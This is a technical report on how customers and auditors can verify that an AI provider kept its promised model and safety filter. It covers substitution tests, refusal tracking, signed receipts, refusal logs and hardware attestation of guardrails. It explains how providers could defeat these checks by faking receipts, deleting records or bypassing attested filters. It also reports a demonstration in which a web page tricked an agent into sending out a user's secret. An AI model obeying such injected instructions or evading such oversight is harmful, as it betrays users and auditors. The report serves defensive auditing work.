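MMD²(*M*, *P*) = *s*² × MMD²(*Q*, *P*)

With *s* = 0.2, only 4% of the original signal remains. The auditor would need far more replies to detect it, and the provider could reduce *s* further whenever it suspected a test.

Cai and colleagues got a much stronger signal from log probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each token was. But few providers reveal them in full, and the auditor needs a copy of the model for comparison, which rules out most commercial models. Hardware and software also cause small differences. Even with randomness switched off, replies from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies over 100 questions. A difference may therefore mean only that the provider uses another kind of chip.

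### Newer tests and what they need

Chauvin and colleagues avoid the need for a trusted copy by comparing a service with its own past. Their method, B3IT, looks for inputs on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. If *g* is the gap between the model's scores for the two tokens, and *T* is the temperature (the setting that controls randomness), the probability of choosing the first is

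*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*/*T*))

At a temperature of 0.01 and a gap of zero, each token appears half the time. If a tiny change to the weights increases the gap to 0.05, the first token appears 99.3% of the time. On an ordinary input with a gap of 5, the model would give the same token before and after the change, so the tester would not notice it.

Chauvin and colleagues tested their method on small open models that they had deliberately altered. Given one changed and one unchanged model, it would correctly identify the changed one about 90% of the time. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at the prices of one commercial model. The best rival method that also used only text output came close to this accuracy only at $67 a year. They then monitored 53 commercial services once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the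 company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

If an unchanged model is equally likely to produce either of two tokens, three samples will all match one time in four, so a single input can easily mislead. Chauvin and colleagues used five inputs and counted only changes that lasted at least four days, so they could have missed shorter ones. They found suitable inputs on 78% of the 131 services they searched. Testers also need to see the first token the model produces, which they cannot do if the service hides the model's reasoning.

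Other recent methods are built for particular situations. *KBF* (2026) checks companies that resell access to well-known models, identifying each model by the limits of its knowledge. It caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved the reseller meaningful money, and wrongly flagged none of 16 honest services. Sixteen is a small sample, and a method that wrongly flagged one honest service in ten would still clear all 16 about 19% of the time. KBF also needs the official service for comparison, but the district already buys from the official provider and has nothing more trustworthy to compare it with.

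*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses the case where a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Most replies then look normal, but a few look very unlikely for the promised model. An honest provider's settings, such as temperature or a default system prompt, tend to shift all the replies together. API-TAIL searches for those few unlikely replies, and it detected low rates of substitution with a small number of questions.

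Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose a check that requires the provider's cooperation. An auditor chooses a secret set of words for each model and trains a small add-on that makes the model use them slightly more often in the reasoning summaries shown to users. The auditor later counts these words to check which model wrote a summary. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their check covers only the summary if a provider has the promised model write the summary and a cheaper model write the answer. Proofs tied to a committed model could cover the answer too, but would require much more computation.

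### Tracking refusals over time

All of these methods test for a different model, but the district mainly wants to know whether a safeguard changed. A more direct approach is to repeat sensitive requests for months and record which ones the service refuses.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents AI Watchman, a public system for tracking LLM content moderation over time. The system regularly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 topics, from gun policy to subjects censored in China. It also submitted the text to OpenAI's separate moderation filter. The models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the requests.

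Some results matched OpenAI's announcements, such as fewer refusals from GPT-5 than from GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 also began refusing much more material about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 started refusing text about medication abortion in early September, and OpenAI had announced neither change. Dai and colleagues note that Texas legislators passed a bill on mailing abortion drugs at about the same time, but only as a starting point for investigation. The timing alone can't show whether OpenAI reacted to the bill, retrained a filter for another reason or changed something unrelated.

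Calm encyclopedia text is also a poor test of the tutor's filter, because the filter should rarely block it. Random questions from students would be little better. If one ordinary reply in 5,000 scored between 0.80 and 0.95, a sample of 1,000 replies would have about an 82% chance of containing none of them, in which case the change of threshold would not affect the results.

### What a drop in blocked replies would mean

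The district would do better with test conversations written for this range of scores. Suppose that in March its auditor, who can see the scores, prepares 40 conversations that usually lead to replies scoring between 0.80 and 0.95. The auditor runs them every Monday from an ordinary student account, and the filter blocks 38 or 39 of them each week through 6 April, but only four on 13 April.

Such a drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The provider may have raised the threshold, retrained the filter so that it gives the same replies lower scores, or improved the model or the system prompt so that the tutor answers more carefully and the filter has less to block. The auditor could check the last possibility by reading the new replies, but could not tell the first two apart from outside. B3IT would not distinguish them either, because neither affects the first token of a harmless reply.

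The district might not need to know which explanation is right to complain about the lack of notice. Its terms require 30 days' notice before any change to the snapshot, the system prompt, the filter or its settings, so making any of these changes without notice would be a breach. The provider could still blame something the terms don't mention, such as quantisation. The result would at least give the district a good reason to use its right to inspect in April, while the logs were recent, and perhaps to suspend the tutor before the 20th.

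Even so, the 13 April result covers the auditor's conversations rather than the student's. To establish which threshold the filter applied to the harmful reply, the district needs a record made when the tutor sent it.

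## Receipts and logs of individual requests

A request receipt is a service's signed account of what it did with one request. If the tutor had issued one with every reply since March, the district would have a receipt for the harmful reply, made within seconds of it and before anyone knew there would be a dispute.

### One reply, step by step

Suppose the student's message reaches the provider's server at 14:07 on 20 April. The software first hashes the message. The district must be able to repeat this step later, but two programs can store the same message as different bytes, for instance if one adds spaces. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026), a proposed receipt format, therefore sets rules for spacing, numbers and the order of the fields.

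The software then looks up the terms and filter settings that apply. The model writes a reply and the filter scores it. The software adds the score, the decision and the time, signs the whole record and sends it along with the reply. An honest receipt might look like this:

```
Receipt number:   48213
Time:             20 April 14:07:31 UTC
Terms:            school-tutor, version 3
Route:            web app
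Model snapshot:   tutor-0214
Request hash:     19ac...7e02
Reply hash:       d05b...41f8
Filter:           reply-filter 3.2
Filter settings:  5b21...c90e
Score:            0.90
Action:           delivered
Signature:        made with the provider's receipt key
```

The provider later enters the record in a log and supplies an inclusion proof, as it would for the terms themselves. The settings value differs from a83f...12de, the commitment in the March terms, so the receipt would show that the provider had changed the filter's settings. Since the log contains no notice of a change, the district would need hardly any other evidence.

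Chat services usually send a reply in pieces as the model writes it. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, a design for signing exchanges with AI services, links the pieces in a chain. In simplified form,

*c*₀ = H(request hash), and *c*ᵢ = H(*c*ᵢ₋₁, H(*i*, piece *i*))

The provider signs the last link. Dropping, adding or reordering a piece changes that link. The chain starts from the request, so nobody can attach the reply to a different request.

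Some formats would not record what the district needs. In Chueayen's format, the outcome field shows only whether the request was passed to the model, so the harmful exchange would be marked "ALLOWED". The tutor's filter acts on the reply afterwards, and the receipt would not record what it did. The provider could not add a score either, because Chueayen tells verifiers to reject any receipt with extra fields. The contract should therefore list the fields that each receipt must contain.

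### What the provider's signature establishes

The provider fills in every field of the receipt, so the signature proves only what the provider said it did. According to Chueayen, a valid receipt does not show when it was made, whether the named model ran, whether the issuer left out other decisions, or whether the decision was correct.

Adding fields to a signed reply, such as a hash of the model's weights, does not prove which model ran. Unless something independent checks the hash, the provider can copy it from the promised model while running another. In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) proposed including this hash in every signed reply, as part of an "unbroken chain" of evidence going back to the training data. The scheme also signs with P-256, which is now under suspicion.

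Receipts are still much better evidence than server logs. The provider could edit its logs in May, after the district complained, but it cannot edit a receipt the district already has. To deceive the district, it would have to issue false receipts from 10 April onwards, before it knew which reply would cause trouble. An engineer who loosened the filter and forgot about the notice clause would not falsify receipts, so the software would record the new settings in each one.

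Deliberate lies are also hard to keep consistent. Suppose the provider programmed its receipts to show the March settings. A delivered reply with a score of 0.90 would then be an obvious breach, so the receipt would need a false score too, say 0.60. But the district has the transcript, and the reply hash means that the provider, in Sharif's words, "cannot deny generating a specific output for a specific input". An auditor could run reply-filter 3.2 on the transcript and get 0.90 instead of 0.60.

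To do this, the auditor needs an authentic copy of the filter, such as one the provider committed to in March. The result would show that the filter should have blocked the reply under the March terms, but not whether someone had raised the threshold or the filter had crashed.

### The Grok images of January 2026

The most detailed proposal for logging refusals followed an incident in which outsiders could count the harmful outputs but not check the refusals. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photos of real women and children to make them appear undressed or in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly.

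*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. It conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a random sample of 20,000 images to estimate that Grok made just over three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. The figure for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

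By 3 January Grok's account had posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). On 8 January X restricted image creation to paying users. The following week the company said it had "implemented technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*).

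The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how nine Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot with photos of themselves and one another. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 at the end of the month. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta declined the same or nearly the same requests. The company's statement concerned Grok's public account, so the results do not strictly contradict it. Conger and colleagues noted that the restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app and website.

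In the 24 cases where Grok did not comply, it called the request inappropriate only seven times. In the others, it sent no answer, a generic error message or a picture of someone else. The reporters could not always tell whether a safeguard had worked or the system had failed. X and xAI did not answer questions about what had changed between the two tests.

Regulators also had to gather evidence from outside. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, opened a case on 12 January and used its legal powers to demand information. It also planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March, according to its *Transparency notice* (2023), which it updates as new research begins. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as still open in October, without a finding. The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in December, when Vergnolle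 wrote in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok.

### Attempts, refusals and errors

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) uses the Grok incident to motivate a logging scheme. Kamimura writes that the system generated millions of harmful images while the provider claimed its moderation was working. This account omits the early admission of lapses, but outsiders did lack a way to verify refusals.

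Under the January 2026 draft, the service creates a signed ATTEMPT record when a request arrives, before any safety check begins. The record contains a hash of the prompt, the type of input, the time and a unique identifier, and may also name the model and the content policy. After the check, the service creates exactly one outcome record with the same identifier. DENY means that it refused, GENERATE that it produced something, and ERROR that the system failed. The service registers all these records in a SCITT log. Once it has dealt with every request,

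attempts = denials + generations + errors

Suppose the tutor's log for 20 April contains 10,000 attempts and their outcomes, which are 9,930 generations, 60 denials and 10 errors. If the provider deletes only the generation record for the harmful reply, the log has 9,999 outcomes for 10,000 attempts, and an auditor can find the attempt without one. The auditor has to match each attempt to its outcome, because the totals would also be equal if one attempt had two outcomes and another had none. Kamimura leaves this check to auditors, since SCITT logs do not perform it.

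Separate records for refusals and errors would have helped the Reuters reporters if xAI had labelled them honestly. The scheme fits the district's case less well. A DENY record can include a risk score, but a GENERATE record has no field for one. The harmful reply would count as a generation, so the score of 0.90 would be missing unless the contract required the provider to add it, which the format allows.

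The equation also fails to reveal a deletion if the provider removes both the attempt and its outcome. The log would then contain 9,999 attempts, 60 denials, 9,929 generations and 10 errors, which balances. Kamimura acknowledges that the scheme cannot detect a request that the service never logged, and refers readers to trusted hardware for that problem.

When records are registered therefore matters. For voluntary use, Kamimura suggests sending records to the log once a day. A provider that learned of the incident at 16:00 could drop both records before the evening upload. The strictest option is to register records within seconds. If the tutor had to register each attempt before the model began to answer, the provider would not yet know which requests it might want to hide.

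A provider could also make its safeguards appear more active by sending itself harmful prompts and refusing them, and every record would be valid. *Refusal Transparency* (July 2026), a separate proposal, addresses a related trick with signed refusal records that a ledger prepared in advance cannot match.

No standards body has endorsed these proposals, though their formats may be sound. They are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can write and which "have no formal status", according to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts*. SCITT is a published IETF standard, but drafts that build on it do not share that status. Kamimura's draft had reached revision 04 by October but was still an individual submission. Several drafts come from vendors, including Chueayen's from Aqta Technologies and Sharif's from CyberSecAI. Sharif's draft expired on 2 October.

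### Records that survive a crash

A provider has to decide when to send the receipt. It can do so while the record is still in the computer's memory, or wait until the disk confirms that it has stored the record. If it doesn't wait, a crash can destroy the record after the district has received the receipt. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a prototype and measured what waiting costs, using an Apple M4 Pro processor, four parallel threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes:

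| What the program does before it answers | Requests per second | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the policy and keeps no record | 1,717,597 | 0.001 ms |
| Signs a record and leaves it in a memory buffer | 27,193 | 0.14 ms |
| Signs a record and forces it to disk | about 242 | 16 ms |

More threads did not raise the last figure, because the program writes records one at a time to keep them in order. The program is still fast enough for a school tutor. A 16-millisecond delay is trivial when a model takes seconds to write a reply. If 20,000 students each sent a message every two minutes, the tutor would receive about 167 requests a second, which one such machine could handle. A much larger service would have to use many machines or write records to disk in groups, and Beshane tested neither.

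The prototype's receipts also contain a field that is true only if the record reached the disk. If the provider could not find its record for 20 April during a dispute, it could believably blame a crash if the field were false, but that explanation would be much weaker if the field were true.

Beshane acknowledges that the prototype cannot show that a model ran or that the policy check ran correctly, and that it does not establish compliance with any law. It accepts the model's name, the user's identity and the time from whoever calls it, without checking them. Requests that bypass it leave no record. Someone with the signing key could keep two histories, and an administrator could restore an older copy of the whole log.

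In an earlier paper, Beshane reported performance that the released prototype did not reproduce, and so had reason to be careful. The new tests were limited to a single machine and a simple text-matching rule, with no AI model involved.

### Catching deleted records

Receipts can reveal omissions that a log alone would not. Suppose the provider issues a receipt for every reply but leaves some records out of the log. A user who kept the receipt for an omitted record can ask for that record and its inclusion proof, and the provider will not be able to supply them.

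Let *p* be the probability that a user keeps and checks the receipt for any one record. One deletion escapes notice with probability 1 − *p*. If users act independently, *k* deletions all escape with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

P(at least one noticed) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If users check one receipt in a hundred, *p* = 0.01, and the results are:

| Records deleted | Chance that someone notices |
|---|---|
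| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

Deleting many records is therefore risky even if hardly anyone checks, but deleting a single record almost always succeeds. The harmful reply of 20 April is an exception, because the district knows about it and will look for its record. The formula is more relevant to replies that nobody complained about. If the tutor sent 50,000 replies a day and one in 5,000 scored between 0.80 and 0.95, the higher threshold let through about 110 such replies from 10 to 20 April. Deleting all 110 records would carry a 67% risk of discovery.

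These figures assume that users' checks are independent, which may well be false. If the tablets in a classroom save either all their receipts or none, deleting 500 records from five classrooms is only as likely to be discovered as deleting five independent records, about 5%. The figures also assume that the provider cannot tell who checks. If only schools with lawyers ask for proofs, the provider can delete everyone else's records without being discovered.

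Another assumption is that every request gets a receipt. Guan's design lets the user's software mark the signature as required, so the service has to return an error instead of an unsigned reply. But the provider writes the tutor's app and could leave that setting out. Users also need to see the same log and have somewhere to report a missing record, or each school may dismiss its own case as a glitch. Finally, the formula covers only missing records, so a false record would pass this check.

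The district could raise *p* cheaply by running a program on its own network that saved every receipt and checked a random tenth of them. With *p* = 0.1, the district would have a 90% chance of discovering tampering after just 22 deletions. Consecutive receipt numbers, which both Sharif and Beshane use, also help. If the district holds receipts 48212 and 48214, the provider has to explain what happened to 48213.

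### Who should sign the receipt

The provider knows most about each request but also has the most to hide. Two other parties could sign instead of it or as well:

| Signer | What the signer sees directly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Request, reply, score and settings | It is the party under suspicion |
| Gateway between the school and the provider | Request and reply | It cannot see the filter |
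| Independent company that runs the filter | Each reply it receives, the score and the settings | The provider can skip it or collude with it |

A gateway is a server that passes messages between the school and the provider. If it removes students' names on the way, the hash of the original message will no longer match what the provider received. Guan proposes that the gateway sign a statement linking the hashes from before and after the change. The district still has to trust the gateway, and some intermediaries are not trustworthy. In an audit that Guan cites, 45.83% of the tested endpoints from unofficial resellers of AI models failed a check of the model's identity.

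The third row applies an idea from *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), which concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person by calling other services. The agent or its operator normally writes the log of the agent's actions, even though the log is meant to check them. In Figuera's Sello protocol, the service that receives the agent's call signs the receipt with its own key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a transparency log. Each receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time and 467 bytes.

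Sello would not help with the tutor as it stands, because the provider is the party that receives the student's request. Sello would help if an independent company ran the filter. The provider would send each reply to that company, which would sign the score and its decision. If a student received a reply whose receipt read "0.90, block", the receipt would show that the provider had ignored the filter.

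Figuera admits that an agent can avoid leaving receipts by not calling any service. The provider could similarly skip the filter, but the district would then have a reply without a matching receipt, which is a clear warning. Figuera also notes that a log could return ten valid receipts when twenty exist, so the district would need some assurance that it had received them all.

The largest obstacle is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero because services have no incentive to issue such receipts. An independent filter company would have an incentive if school districts refused to buy a tutor without receipts.

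### The privacy cost

Records that can settle a dispute about a tutor also contain information about children. Publishing only hashes does not fully protect the children, because anyone with access to the log could hash a short message such as "I want to hurt myself" and search for a match. If the record also contains a session number or a pseudonym, the match might be traced to a particular student. Chueayen therefore tells providers to treat request hashes as potentially personal data.

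Kamimura suggests access controls, limits on the number of queries and shorter retention. A better protection is to record a commitment to each message instead of a plain hash, and to give the random value used in the commitment only to the district. The district could then still prove which message a receipt refers to. Chueayen suggests using a secret key for a similar purpose but withholding it from verifiers, so outsiders could not reproduce the hash without the provider's help.

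Even without the text of the messages, the times of the records show when a student was awake and how often they asked for help. Sello encrypts its receipts but leaves visible which service signed each one and a reference that links receipts from the same login token. The tutor's provider could avoid most of this exposure by keeping the individual records private and publishing only the root of each day's hash tree. Private records are also easier to erase, because entries in an append-only public log cannot be deleted. Destroying the random values would still make the log's hashes useless to anyone trying to guess the messages.

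A receipt is of little use unless somebody keeps the message it refers to. Kamimura forbids storing the original prompt in the log, to keep the log from becoming a collection of harmful material, but an auditor who has only hashes cannot judge whether a refusal was right. The provider does not have to keep the messages for as long as the scores, so the district should keep its own transcripts of any conversations it may need to dispute, under strict access rules.

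## Hardware attestation that a guardrail ran

In the receipts described so far, the provider's own software reports what the filter did, and the provider can change that software. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated region of a computer whose contents even the machine's administrator cannot read or alter. The hardware can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it loaded there, so changes to that program are visible. Intel and AMD build TEEs into server processors, and Amazon's cloud offers one called Nitro Enclaves.

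### Checking one reply

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe a procedure that would work for the tutor as follows:

1. The provider loads the program that runs the filter into the TEE. The hardware computes a hash of the program, called the *measurement*: *m* = H(program).
2. A student's request *x* arrives. The program obtains a reply *r* from the model, applies the filter and hashes both texts: *d* = H(*x*, *r*).
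3. The hardware signs the two hashes together: *a* = Sign(*sk* of the hardware, (*m*, *d*)).
4. The district's software receives *r* and *a*. It checks the signature with certificates that lead back to the hardware's maker, recomputes *d* from its own copy of the conversation, and compares *m* with the measurement named in the signed terms.

The provider never holds the hardware's key, so it cannot write an attestation itself. It also cannot attach a genuine attestation to a different reply, because *d* would not match. The district can rely on *d* only because the code that computes it is part of the measured program.

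The March terms would need one more line for this, such as "Measurement: 6e0b...44a1". The district can't learn anything about the program from that hash alone. An auditor has to read the source code, compile it and confirm that the result has the same hash. This works only if the same code always compiles to the same file, and many build tools insert dates or other details that change between runs. According to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, neither Apple nor Meta has fully solved this problem for its private AI cloud.

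*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that attestation identifies a program but doesn't show whether the program is any good. A program with no filter at all would get an equally valid attestation. The paper also lists the user's checking software among the things that must be correct. If the provider wrote the app that checks the attestations, it could make the app display a green tick every time, so the district should get its checking software from someone else.

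### Where the provider keeps the threshold

Whether the district would notice the change of 10 April depends on when the program reads its settings. If filter.json is part of the package that the hardware measures, the provider has to restart the filter with a new package to change the threshold:

H(program, threshold 0.80) = 6e0b...44a1

H(program, threshold 0.95) = c39f...7d20

The district's software would reject the first reply after the restart, ten days before the incident. The rejection would not show whether the threshold had gone up or down, or whether an engineer had just corrected a spelling mistake. But the terms require notice of any change to the filter or its settings, so the district could ask for the new file that day.

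If the program instead downloads filter.json from the provider's server after it starts, the measurement covers the instruction to download the file but not the file's contents. The measurement is therefore 6e0b...44a1 with either threshold, and the harmful reply that scored 0.90 would arrive with a valid attestation. Engineers often prefer this arrangement simply because it lets them adjust a setting without restarting the service.

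The provider can keep that convenience if the measured program also hashes the settings it uses for each request:

*d* = H(*x*, *r*, H(settings))

| How the program gets the threshold | Does a change need a restart? | What the district sees on 10 April |
|---|---|---|
| In the measured package | Yes | The measurement no longer matches the terms |
| Downloaded later, with its hash in each attestation | No | The same measurement with a new settings hash |
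| Downloaded later and not recorded | No | No difference |

*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes a general form of the second arrangement. Each attestation would contain separate hashes for the model, the serving code and the active policies, including the filter's. The provider would also record every signed policy change in a tamper-evident log. With separate hashes, the district could see that the filter's settings had changed while the model had not.

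If the threshold is secret and the rest of the package is public, filter.json also needs a long random value, as in a commitment. Otherwise, outsiders could guess thresholds and check each guess against the measurement.

### The Proof-of-Guardrail experiment

Jin and colleagues were concerned that developers might advertise a guardrail but skip it or misconfigure it. Their solution is an open-source "wrapper" program that contains the guardrail and its configuration. The hardware measures both at launch. The wrapper then loads the developer's agent and passes all its inputs, outputs and tool calls through the guardrail. The hardware does not measure the agent, so the developer can keep its system prompt and other details secret.

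They tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an Amazon Nitro Enclave. One test used Llama Guard 3, a model from Meta that classifies messages as safe or unsafe:

| Step | Ordinary machine | Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Checking content with Llama Guard | 421 ms | 547 ms |
| Generating the reply | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms |
| Creating the attestation | none | 98 ms |

A student would wait about a second longer for each reply. In the other test, a fact-checking program looked up the agent's claims on the web, and the total time rose from about 18 to 23 seconds. The average increase over the two tests was 34%, mostly because of the encryption and network relays the enclave needs. Individual times varied widely. Checking an attestation took only 5 ms on the user's side.

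The enclave machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary machine that could run the same agent, mainly because the guardrail's whole software environment, including an operating system, has to fit in the enclave's memory. This ratio probably exaggerates the cost for a school tutor, since a provider with thousands of students already pays for much larger machines. Even at full price, one enclave machine costs about $140 a month.

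Jin and colleagues also simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the reply in another 100, and verification failed every time. Hashes and signatures are meant to detect such changes, so the tests mainly confirm that the software works as designed. The unmeasured agent is a more worrying source of attack, because it runs in the same enclave and might execute commands that bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues describe this risk and suggest restricting the developer's part to prompt text that cannot execute, but they did not simulate such an attack.

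The filter itself performed poorly. Of the messages it flagged as unsafe, 59% really were (its precision), and it caught 54% of all unsafe messages (its recall). The usual combined score is

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

Nearly half the unsafe messages got past the guardrail, even though it had provably run. A malicious developer could make this worse by testing harmful wordings on the open-source guardrail until one passed. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting or advertising proof that the guardrail ran as proof of safety.

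Their experiment also left both AI models outside the enclave. The wrapper used outside services to call Llama Guard and GPT-5.1, which wrote the agent's replies. The attestation shows that the wrapper requested a verdict on each message and acted on it, but not which model produced the verdict. The wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine service, but the user must decide whether to trust that service.

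In the district's case, the provider would run the outside service itself. If the wrapper called reply-filter 3.2 on another of the provider's servers, the provider could retrain or replace the filter without changing the measurement. The terms should therefore require the filter model to run inside the TEE, with a hash of its weights in the measured package. This is practical for many filters. Llama Guard 3, for example, has only 8 billion parameters, and Nvidia's H100 chips can run far larger models in a protected mode.

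### Receipts and policies from inside a TEE

A hardware attestation for every reply adds about a tenth of a second each time. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, reduce this cost by having the program create its own key pair inside the TEE at launch. The hardware signs the new public key once, along with the measurement, and the program then signs its records itself:

*a* = Sign(*sk* of the hardware, (*m*, *pk* of the program))

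receipt = Sign(*sk* of the program, record)

With this method, the tutor could issue the same request receipts as before, with the score, settings and action, but signed with a key that the provider does not hold. Nobody at the provider could enter a false score of 0.60 without changing the program, which would change the measurement. This is probably the most useful thing a TEE could do for the district.

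Duddu and colleagues designed KNOX for regulators who want to test AI agents before release. For each user request, a planning model lists the actions the agent should need. A monitor inside the TEE compares every action with the list, blocks those that do not match and records each decision in a chain of hashes. One hardware attestation covers the whole run, and attestation adds less than 1% to the running time. The monitor applies most rules by exact comparison, but it uses a language model to judge whether an action complies with privacy law. Duddu and colleagues say they can measure that model's accuracy but cannot prove it.

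KNOX has the same gap as the downloaded threshold. The hardware measures the system at launch, but KNOX later installs new restrictions for each request, limiting what the agent may ask the operating system to do. The attestation covers the list of permitted operations only indirectly and cannot by itself confirm that KNOX installed the restrictions. Duddu and colleagues suggest, as future work, adding a hash of the installed restrictions to a register that the hardware signs.

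*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to data that leaves a TEE. Its system, CORDE, releases user data only after a ledger in a second TEE has stored the exact contents, the recipient and the reason. In a demonstration, a web page tricked an agent into sending a user's secret to an outside address. The agent's answer mentioned only a café's opening hours, but the user could see in the ledger that the secret had been sent. Across 723 test tasks, recording each disclosure before releasing it increased the average task time by 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds.

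The tutor's provider could adopt the same order of events by making the program hold back each reply until the ledger confirms its record. The provider could then no longer wait until the evening of 20 April and leave both the attempt and its outcome out of the log. CORDE's users also check the ledger's public key before they send anything, so a provider cannot write to one ledger and show them another. A provider can still destroy records, but the user then gets an error message instead of a list that looks complete.

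### Private inference services

Several companies already run attested AI services, mainly to show that they cannot read their customers' prompts. Shiina and colleagues note that Apple publishes the measurements for its Private Cloud Compute in a transparency log. Meta's *private processing technical whitepaper*, on AI features in WhatsApp, presents attestation as a guarantee of which code handles the data. *OpenPcc* (2026) calls the assurances of Google's equivalent service difficult to verify because Google has released neither the source code nor the finished program, although it has published a summary of an outside audit.

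Some smaller companies publish more. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes services such as Phala and NEAR AI, which run open-source code and keep public logs of attestations and code changes. An auditor can use these logs to find out what ran on a particular day, as the district would want to do in May for 20 April. Phala says on its product page, *Private Inference*, that every route returns an attestation report and a signed receipt. The models listed there include "GLM 5.3 Uncensored", whose name suggests that somebody has removed its safeguards. An attestation for that model would be just as valid as one for a carefully filtered model.

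Both companies had security failures in November 2026. At Phala, intruders breached a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE. At NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code inside the TEE by exploiting two flaws in the approved software, including a control route with no password. A measurement taken at launch would not have changed during that attack. Outside reviewers had noted the missing password in August but did not see how an attacker could use it. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, in 2025, and admits to being one of several volunteers who missed a flaw at a third company, Venice. Publishing the code helps the district only if skilled people examine it.

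The largest AI companies have been slower to offer attested inference. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September survey, found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not offer it through the interfaces customers use to reach their models. However, the hardware was ready, and the survey concluded that companies could comply if a regulator required attestation within two or three years. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI began testing such a service with a small group of business customers on 25 November.

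OpenAI's test is also primarily about privacy. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a companion system that checks conversations for misuse and tells OpenAI the type of activity without showing its staff the content. A customer might still be unable to confirm which filter settings were in force. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that attestation can also support safety guardrails, and lists software updates among the remaining challenges.

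Every legitimate update produces a new measurement, which the district's software will reject until somebody approves it. The tutor's provider could enter each new measurement in the public log with its 30 days' notice, so the district could approve it in advance. For an emergency fix, the district would have to approve the measurement the same day or accept that the tutor stops working.

### What the district still has to trust

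The district has to trust the hardware's maker to certify only keys that are inside its hardware. If the maker certified any other key, whoever held it could sign false attestations. Intel and AMD have little reason to help a tutoring company deceive a school. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence also depends on the TEE's design and an up-to-date list of approved measurements. Software-only proofs remove the need to trust a hardware maker, but they need far more computation.

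The cloud operator may be a bigger concern. Amazon provides the hardware for Nitro Enclaves, runs the cloud and signs the attestations. Relying on Amazon was reasonable in Jin and colleagues' experiment because the developer under suspicion was a separate party. But if the tutor's provider ran its own cloud with a similar system, it would be vouching for itself. The district should then ask for attestations that lead back to an independent chip maker.

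A provider with its own data centre also has physical access to the machines. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that researchers disclosed practical physical attacks on TEEs in 2025 and that a full fix requires new hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that AMD has so far introduced mitigations for some of the weaknesses.

Even flawless hardware can attest only to replies that pass through it. The provider could run the attested filter for the auditor's test account and answer students from an ordinary server. It could also bypass the attested filter by accident, for instance by protecting the web app but forgetting the tablet app or the fallback model. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes an attested gateway that ties each request to its permitted route and to the result the user receives, but its prototype in Amazon's cloud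 demonstrated only one live route. The district's own software should also refuse to display any reply that lacks a valid attestation.

With attestation, customers must enforce such a rule themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI chips that could enforce it instead. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that controls what goes in and out. Developers could encrypt a model so that only approved chips could run it, and only with the intended safeguards in place. Petrie and colleagues mainly want to let rival states verify agreements about AI, so they want the enclosures to withstand attacks by governments, which is much stronger protection than a school needs. They concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

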